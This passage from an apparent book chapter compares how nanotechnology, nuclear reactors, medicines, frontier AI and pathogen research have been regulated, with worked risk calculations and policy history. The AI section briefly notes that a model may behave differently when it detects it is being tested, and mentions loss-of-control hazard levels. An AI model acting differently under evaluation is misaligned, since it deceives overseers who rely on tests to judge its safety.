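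Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought voluntary rules were too weak. In an essay for Wired (2000), he wrote that the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was likely within 20 years, and that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shared a new danger because their products could copy themselves. Drexler had suggested releasing defensive machines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that such a system might attack the biosphere. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them.

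Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the international convention of 1972. Under his proposal, governments would enforce relinquishment by inspecting laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would swear an oath and report violations. Joy did not say who would decide which research was too dangerous. He admitted that inspection would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because companies would be developing these technologies for commercial uses and would want to protect their secrets.

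The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Jacobstein later attacked the precedent of the biological weapons treaty, noting that it had been massively violated from the beginning. In a May 2000 review of the Foresight guidelines, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. This would have given insurers a financial reason to estimate the danger, though none could pay for the loss of the biosphere.

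### A moratorium or an international administration

In *The Big Down* (2003), the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, proposed an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials while a public process examined their effects on health, the environment and society. It said molecular manufacturing should not proceed, "even in the laboratory", without broad public understanding and assessment. A technology's promoters would bear the burden of proof. An International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies would judge the dangers, and a new United Nations centre would monitor companies and advise governments. National governments would impose the moratorium, since neither international body would have the power to halt a technology.

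The group did not say what finding would end the moratorium. It did say that society needs a full generation to understand a new technology, so a moratorium that strictly followed this view could have kept new nanomaterials off the market into the late 2020s. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that nanotechnology officials and observers found the group's questions important but its recommendations misguided. *The Smaller the Better*, a critical article in *Reason* magazine, pointed out that the group's director, Pat Mooney, had himself described how nanotechnology might end hunger and disease. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American group, warned in a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now that a worldwide shutdown would push research underground and create a black market.

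The Center's founders, Phoenix and Treder (2003), argued in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* that most of the frightening scenarios involved either dangerous products or tiny machines running loose. They proposed confining molecular manufacturing to a fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled "nanofactory", which could not escape and which people could use widely. An international administration would oversee its use. The administration would have to combine the jobs of a security service, a commercial regulator and a public library, because some designs would be weapons, others would be private property, and others would do most good if everyone could copy them.

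This plan came closer than the others to a permanent body with both knowledge and power, but by the Center's own forecast there was little time to build it. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Chris Phoenix, the Center's research director, as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within ten years. In the Center's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Mike Treder, its executive director, estimated that creating the administration might take twenty years. The Center therefore wanted governments to begin before anyone could show that an assembler would work, but no government did.

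### What governments did

The United States was then spending heavily to promote nanotechnology. A 2003 law authorised nearly $3.7 billion for research over four years, along with public hearings and a centre to study social and ethical effects. According to Foresight Institute's *let the nanotech wars begin*, none of the money was for research on Drexler's proposals, which the programme's representatives considered "too far out" even for a feasibility study.

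Congress did order a single feasibility study from the National Academy of Sciences. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) records that the study committee heard from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in February 2005. The committee reported in 2006 that theorists could calculate how molecular manufacturing systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions that real ones would achieve. It recommended experiments to test the theory. The committee's task was to judge whether the technology would work, and it had no power over anyone's research.

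The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology in June 2003. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* (2004), found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and treated them as too remote to concern regulators. The academies were more worried about free nanoparticles and nanotubes, and advised regulators to treat these as new chemicals even when the same substance was already on sale in larger pieces. They wanted an independent scientific committee to assess nanoparticles before companies used them in consumer products such as cosmetics, and opposed releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted soil until researchers knew more. They did not recommend a general moratorium.

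The emphasis was closer to the campaigners' than it might seem. In *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003), ETC Group noted that only four of the 80 pages in its own report discussed molecular manufacturing. Materials already in factories could harm workers now, and governments could apply existing chemical laws to them.

### A carbon nanotube under American law

Carbon nanotubes show how those laws work. They are rolled sheets of carbon atoms, very strong and light, and some are long, thin and stiff like asbestos fibres. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long ones caused the same kind of inflammation and lesions as long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not.

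The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. The EPA did not consider smaller particles of a listed substance, such as silver, to be a new chemical if their molecular identity was unchanged. But nanotubes have a different molecular structure from graphite, and in October 2008 the agency announced that makers of nanotubes might have to submit notices.

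The British firm Thomas Swan submitted one early notice, for nanotubes with several concentric walls. The EPA had little information about the product, so it reasoned from other particles that lodge in the lungs and do not dissolve, and concluded that the nanotubes might damage the lungs. It negotiated an order that let the company go ahead if exposed workers wore protective clothing and full-face respirators and the company paid for a 90-day inhalation study in rats. Because such an order binds only the company that signs it, the EPA issued a rule in 2010 requiring anyone who planned to make or use the same nanotubes without similar protections to give 90 days' notice.

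The agency could have gone further and forbidden production. But under the original act, a company could begin manufacturing when the review period ended unless the EPA had acted. The law did not require companies to test a chemical before submitting a notice, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices contained health or safety test data. The EPA therefore had to justify any restriction with less information about the chemical than its maker could have obtained.

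Congress changed this in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical, and the company cannot start until it does:

| The EPA's finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start |
| The information is insufficient, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The EPA must restrict or forbid production by order |
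| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must restrict or forbid it by order or rule |

The review still lasts 90 days, and the agency can extend it to 180. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. The agency may not consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, which removes C from the halting rule at that stage. These changes shifted only part of the burden of proof to the developer. Companies still have no general duty to test before giving notice, but when evidence is missing, the agency now imposes restrictions, whereas previously production could begin.

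The EPA first asked companies to report voluntarily on nanomaterials that it counted as existing chemicals. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials, and the agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had not been reported. A rule issued in January 2017 made reporting compulsory. Companies that had made or processed such materials in the previous three years had to report once on the quantities, uses, likely exposures and any known health effects. Anyone planning a new form of a nanomaterial generally has to report 135 days before starting. The rule lets the EPA track nanomaterials but does not require new tests or make companies wait for permission. The agency must use its other powers to stop a nanomaterial.

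In December 2024 the EPA revised its procedures for new chemicals to match the 2016 law, confirming that it must make a finding on every notice before manufacture begins. The 2016 test was still in force at the end of 2025.

### No data, no market

The European Union starts from a stricter principle, "No data, no market", which is the title of an article in REACH, its chemicals regulation that took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. The requirements grow with the tonnage, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess the substance's safety. REACH also covers substances that were already in use, so companies had to produce data on thousands of them.

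Most substances do not need prior approval under the law, although the slogan suggests that they do. The agency checks that a registration is complete, and a company can usually begin after three weeks if it hears no objection. Officials later examine the quality of the data for only some registrations. To restrict a chemical throughout the Union, they generally have to show that the risk is unacceptable. The burden on the company is heavier when the Union places a dangerous substance, such as one that causes cancer, on a special list, because the company then has to apply for permission to continue using it.

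A nanotube maker in Europe must therefore produce data that regulators might never request from an American company, but it may wait three weeks, while the American company waits at least three months. Since January 2020 REACH has also required companies to describe the nanoscale forms of their substances and show that each is safe, which partly follows what the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended. A company that makes less than a tonne of a substance a year does not have to register it, which exempts some specialised nanomaterials. In 2020 the European Commission promised a broader revision of REACH, but it had not published a proposal by the end of 2025.

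### Premature alarm or an unwatched risk

The alarm was arguably premature. No one had built an assembler by 2020, when Joy's twenty years ended, and in 2025 supporters of molecular manufacturing were still publishing plans for a first nanofactory. A moratorium on new nanomaterials would have had real drawbacks. It could have held back the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, for example, which carry their genetic material inside fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres wide. The measures regulators chose were much less disruptive, and they dealt with a danger that scientists could test in mice.

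This is a good argument against the ETC Group's moratorium, but not against a ban on autonomous replicators alone. Drexler and Phoenix had argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not need such machines, since ordinary machine tools could build a nanofactory in stages. If they were right, C would have been close to zero for a ban on replicators. The ban would also have prevented very little harm at the time, because nobody was close to building a replicator.

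On the other reading, there is no watchdog, and this has gone unnoticed because there has been no disaster. The American research programme declined to study molecular manufacturing, the National Academy of Sciences had orders to study it only once, and British scientists judged it too remote. Each decision was defensible at the time, but no one had the job of checking whether it was still correct ten years later.

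Chemical law does not fill that gap. REACH's threshold is one tonne, and the American act exempts small quantities made only for research. Those limits suit ordinary chemicals, whose harm depends on the quantity made. A replicator would be dangerous from the first working copy, and Drexler's hypothetical replicators would pass the one-tonne threshold within a day.

In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis (2009) suggested that scientists hold a conference on safety rules when self-replicating machines are imminent, as biologists did for recombinant DNA in 1975. Waiting until then would avoid halting work on a technology that may never arrive, and the many steps needed to build an assembler would probably give some warning. Joy, however, feared that the last step to uncontrolled replication could come suddenly. Lewis's plan would therefore work better if a small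 panel reviewed the field every few years and had to call the conference when experimenters reached a preset milestone, such as a machine that builds a working copy of itself from simple chemicals.

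## Nuclear reactors and medicines: regulators that approve before use

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a commercial power reactor before it can run, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before it can be sold. Both agencies require the developer to prove its case and can refuse permission. They have also operated long enough for economists and engineers to count some of their mistakes.

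A company that wants to build a reactor does most of the safety analysis itself. The NRC's engineers check this analysis, and an independent committee of experts advises on the hazards. The company can apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for both together. The NRC can also close a plant that is already running. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

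### Estimating how often a reactor will melt down

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past meltdowns alone. Instead, they use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency from the failures of parts such as pumps, valves and generators, which break often enough to count. Engineers use an event tree to trace a mishap through the safety systems that might stop it, and a fault tree to trace the failure of one such system back to its possible causes.

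Take an invented example. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, and electric pumps must carry the heat away. If the grid fails, either of two diesel generators can run the pumps. A generator is useless if it fails to start (probability 0.010), stops too soon (0.006) or is under repair (0.004). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 0.02. Emergency power disappears only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004. If the plant loses the grid once in 20 years, and crews fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the frequency of core damage from this cause is

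0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year

or once in 500,000 years of operation.

The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If a tenth of their failures instead have a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.0023, and the frequency of core damage rises nearly sixfold, to about once in 86,000 years. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, a tsunami then disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

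A full assessment adds up many such sequences and then models how radioactive material would spread and whom it would harm. Any sequence the analysts fail to imagine is missing from the total, a weakness Ord and colleagues also found in safety reports on colliders.

### The Rasmussen report and Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, produced the first full assessment of this kind. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. The work took three years and cost $3 million. According to a history by the NRC, some officials hoped to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

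By the time the study appeared, Congress had split up the old commission and given its regulatory work to the NRC. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its executive summary estimated that 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

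Critics attacked the figures, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the summary. In 1977 the agency appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In its September 1978 report, the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion broadcast a few days later, pointed out the irony that the Carter administration was then trying to speed up the approval of new plants.

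Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

The accident improved the reputation of Rasmussen's method. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, but his team had concluded that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger. The study was a good guide to which failures mattered most, even though nobody could rely on its total. A ranking can be right when the total is wrong, because an error that affects every accident sequence equally doesn't change their order.

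### The safety goals and the accident record

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's action plan called for a clearer policy on how much risk is acceptable. NRC's *Task V.A* records that the policy was to cover the trade-off between safety and cost and to include numerical goals as far as was reasonable. The commission adopted two such goals in 1986, and its staff also use two measures that are easier to calculate.

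| Measure | Level | Approximate yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living within a mile | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents | 1 in 2 million |
| Risk of fatal cancer from a reactor, for an average person living within ten miles | 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes | 1 in 500,000 |
| Core damage | Subsidiary objective | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
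| Large early release of radioactive material | Subsidiary objective | 1 in 100,000 per reactor |

The NRC uses these numbers mainly to decide whether new requirements for all plants are worthwhile, and a plant that misses one does not have to close. In 1998 the agency's independent advisers recommended making core damage a fundamental goal, set at 1 in 10,000. In 2000 the staff proposed adding a goal of preventing severe core damage, without a number. The commissioners refused, and the NRC told its staff to state in the policy that the goals were "goals" and not limits.

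The goals also address the average neighbour's risk of death but not evacuations or ruined land, which are much of what makes a nuclear accident a disaster. The Fukushima accident drove more than 150,000 people from their homes, though no one died of acute radiation sickness.

By 2025 the world's power reactors had accumulated about 20,000 years of operation. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted five cores, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years. The NRC's objective of no more than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would allow for two over the period, with about a one in three chance of three or more, so the record does not show that the objective was missed. The record does fit badly with the frequencies of 1 in 100,000 or less that some utilities and designers now calculate. If every reactor had had a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the chance of three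 or more accidents would have been roughly 1 in 900.

The comparison is crude because it mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl had a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and the NRC had no authority over it. (The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards but cannot close a dangerous plant.) American reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,500 combined years of operation. If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, the chance of at least one was about 20 per cent, so half a century of operation is too little to confirm or refute it.

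### Faster licensing since 2025

The NRC's critics think it has focused too much on these small probabilities and too little on C, the loss from reactors that were never built. President Trump made this complaint in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. In the order, Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the losses this causes.

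Licensing cannot be the whole explanation. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and developers finished only two of them. Cheap natural gas and construction costs far above budget would have discouraged the others even under a faster regulator.

The order required the NRC to make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The NRC also had to cut its independent advisory committee to the legal minimum and rewrite its regulations by November 2026. The order further required it to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size, and the resulting rule that companies must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

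Permits have since come quickly. In September 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review. In November it approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical works in Texas, on an 18-month review schedule. Fuelling and running the Texas reactors will require a separate licence (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026).

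The rules have taken longer. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*), missing the order's deadline. In October the NRC completed a rule that lets companies use evidence from reactors already authorised by the Energy and War departments, and another that sets schedules for public hearings. The agency says applicants must still meet the same standards (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*). A third rule, announced in November, limits the independent committee's reviews to new designs and significant safety issues.

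Two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, doubted that the NRC had considered the combined effect of 27 rule changes. In a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they objected especially to a proposal to remove the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement. They asked for the staff's formal dissents and asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had dropped. *Nuclear Power*, an audit the Government Accountability Office published the same month, found that the NRC had also lost about 500 staff on net in two years, most of them through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither.

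None of the newly permitted reactors has started running, so there is no safety record yet to settle the argument. The episode shows that a government can make an approving agency more lenient while leaving its power to refuse intact, by changing its deadlines, its advisers and how much harm it assumes a small dose of radiation causes.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

The FDA relies much less on calculation than the NRC does, because it can require experiments on the finished product. A company that wants to test a new drug in people submits results from animals, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it does not, the company may begin once an ethics board has approved the trial.

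Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and obvious side effects. Phase 2 trials test it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials commonly compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to about 3,000 patients. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

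The FDA can stop a trial at any phase by imposing a clinical hold, for example because volunteers face an unreasonable risk of serious harm or the company has supplied too little information to judge the risks. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials after a British participant developed a neurological illness. British regulators let the trial there resume within a week, but the American trial stayed on hold until late October, when the FDA concluded it was safe to continue.

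The company can run a trial if the FDA does not object, but it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. It submits the full results, and the FDA's doctors and statisticians often reanalyse the data. The agency has traditionally wanted two well-controlled trials that show a benefit. It aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting the application, but the drug stays off the market if it misses that target.

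Stopping a medicine already on sale is harder. Merck voluntarily withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, when a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then it had been on sale for five years and some 20 million Americans had taken it. When a company resists, the FDA normally has to offer it a hearing. A large trial found in 2019 that Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020 but did not do so until 2023.

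### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Companies could once sell a drug without the FDA's approval. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, required them to submit evidence of safety but let them start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. American chemicals law later had a similar default.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, where many women took it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, found the evidence of safety weak. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period, and became more suspicious when British doctors reported nerve damage in patients. In November 1961 German doctors linked the drug to severe deformities in babies. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA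 found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. A company now had to wait for approval before selling a drug and provide evidence that it was safe, along with "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that it worked. The FDA also gained stronger control over experiments on people.

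This put the burden of proof on the maker, though thalidomide was an odd argument for the main new requirement, proof that a drug works. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the problem was its danger. Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law, but only because she was persistent. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the review deadline pass, which would have allowed the drug to be sold. Under the new law, a drug could not be sold until the regulator approved it.

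### What delay costs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments had harmed patients overall. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before 1962, but only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He attributed the whole decline to the amendments and found no sign that they had reduced the share of drugs that did not work. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their spending on medicines. He also argued that delaying a major advance, such as the early drugs for tuberculosis, would do far more harm than another thalidomide.

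William Wardell, a pharmacologist, called the American delay the "drug lag". He found that over the decade to 1971, nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. He estimated that one of the drugs Americans lacked, the heart drug practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But the delay also spared Americans practolol's side effects, which damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings and led its maker to withdraw the tablets in the mid-1970s.

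Later researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States between the early and late 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. These figures suggest that American regulation doubled the cost of a new drug, a serious effect but much smaller than the whole change. The older drugs were also worse than Peltzman's result implied. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

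The lag shrank after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for targets on review speed. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the years of life lost to drugs that later proved unsafe at 56,000, as an extreme upper limit. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding is still a warning for the NRC, which now has an 18-month deadline and fewer staff, whereas the FDA sped up partly by hiring more reviewers.

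The best balance between delay and safety also depends on the disease. The FDA's usual statistical standard gives a useless drug about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial by luck. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best standard would allow around a 25 per cent chance. For diseases that patients survive for many years, the standard could be stricter than it is now. In the halting rule, L and C therefore differ from disease to disease.

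### What a forecaster of catastrophe lacks

Such calculations are possible because drugs fail often and visibly. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the FDA can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit is 3/n after n tests without a failure. Rarer harms appear after approval, when many more people take the drug, and the agency can still act before most of them take it.

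The same rule shows why nuclear engineers need fault trees. To show from experience alone that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, they would need 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which would take the American fleet more than 300 years. Fault trees let them estimate the frequency from how often pumps and generators fail.

Forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe have neither kind of evidence. A century without a disaster shows only that the chance of one was probably below 3 per cent a year, and nobody has counted how often the parts of a runaway replicator fail.

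The two agencies also review specific, well-defined things. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, and a reactor has drawings, a site and an owner. The FDA approves only about 50 new drugs a year and the NRC a handful of reactors, so specialists can spend months or years on each one. A board that reviewed every nanotechnology project, as Posner wanted, would have had thousands of applicants, and their work might have changed completely before the board finished reviewing it.

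### An NRC or an FDA for AI

Artificial intelligence falls between nuclear reactors and medicines. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and evaluators can run the same test on a model thousands of times. But those tests measure small failures, and nobody knows how often small failures lead to catastrophic ones. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so they are not independent in the way that patients are, and many can fail together, as two generators can in the same flood.

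Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wants companies to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. In an October 2026 podcast interview, reported in IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that a drug company has to convince the FDA and spends something like a billion dollars doing it. He thought AI should face at least the same requirement. One of the bills before Congress in 2026 would also require approval before release.

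*Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system in more detail, for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval twice, first to train a very large model and again to deploy it. This is closer to the NRC's separate permissions to build and to operate than to the FDA's single decision on sale. Requiring approval before training is useful because a company could use a dangerous model inside its own laboratory without ever selling it, whereas a medicine harms people only when they take it.

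Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows openly from nuclear regulation. It objects that AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Government scientists would instead sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, like the inspectors whom the NRC stations at every nuclear plant. The best reason to copy the NRC may be that an examiner can check whether a company has the safeguards required for its models' hazard levels without estimating the total probability of a catastrophe.

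The most detailed doubts come from Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA and co-author of the deadline study, and Carson Ezell. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that approval regulation would fit advanced AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. The product is hard to define, the possible harms involve Knightian uncertainty, so their probabilities can't be estimated, and the risks may spread from one user or system to others. Many different people also build, modify and deploy a model, so it is unclear who should apply for approval. They think experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of these difficulties.

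Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, questions whether proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, can define what they would ban. He asks, for example, whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count. He finds it more practical to make laboratories evaluate their internal models before using them to develop the next ones, but asks who would set the criteria. He would rather regulate applications under each industry's existing laws. Others favour a model from finance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that companies and the Trump administration might agree on something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

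Peltzman's argument also applies to AI, since delaying a model that speeds up medical research would lead to the deaths of people nobody could identify. But his case rested on mistakes that end when a drug leaves the market, so a regulator could accept a few more of them in exchange for speed. The argument is weaker for a model that might cause irreversible harm, because a regulator could not count on correcting its mistake. Hinton's billion-dollar fee could drive out smaller AI companies, though a large one would hardly notice it.

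The objection about testing is harder to answer because a model, unlike a pill, may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. *Certified Safe* lists getting reliable experiments and clear requirements for deployment among the main obstacles to its plan. It supports approval regulation but recommends that governments prepare extensively before applying it to frontier models. Reactor engineers had years of records on ordinary pumps and valves, yet the Lewis group still found that Rasmussen had claimed too much certainty.

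## Pathogen research: moratoria and funding pauses

Biologists and their funders have stopped whole classes of experiments several times since 1974. Scientists agreed on the early halts among themselves, and the American government imposed the later ones mainly by withholding research money. No licensing agency like the NRC or the FDA ordered any of them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one species into another and copy them in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, met seven colleagues to consider the danger. Their open letter, which appeared in *Science* that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Berg's group admitted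 that it was judging potential dangers with very little data. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first of its kind in science.

The conference brought about 150 scientists and a few lawyers to Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It ended the moratorium, which had lasted seven months. Most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and a few would have to wait. Most of the people estimating the danger wanted to do the experiments themselves. Posner objected to the collider reviews for the same reason. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

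Berg's group had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to draft safety rules, which became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (*Asilomar Conference*). The NIH's first guidelines, issued in 1976, prescribed precautions for each class of experiment and banned a handful of experiments. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but a company using its own money could legally ignore them. As the feared accidents did not happen, the committee relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed advance approval.

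The guidelines were easy to relax because the NIH could rewrite them without going back to Congress, and it is still rewriting them. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research".

### The flu experiments and the 2014 pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly are controversial. The controversy began with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for humans.

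The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the results. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board first advised removing some details. But in March 2012 it voted unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. The board had no legal power over the journals, and the teams had already made the viruses. Flu researchers had meanwhile announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year.

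Three accidents in 2014 reopened the debate over gain-of-function research. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and the CDC accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None involved gain-of-function research, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the country's safest. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, helped organise a group that wanted scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. A rival group, which included the leaders of both flu teams, answered that the research was safe and essential, and that its unpredictable results made such an analysis difficult.

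In October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause would last until the government had assessed the dangers and adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the agency had let ten of them resume.

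### One in 10,000 or one in 33 billion

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a public health specialist, had tried to calculate the danger. American high-containment laboratories had reported about two staff infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak of an enhanced flu virus at between 5 and 60 per cent. The yearly probability of a pandemic from one laboratory was therefore between

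0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Since such a pandemic might kill tens of millions of people or more than a billion, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

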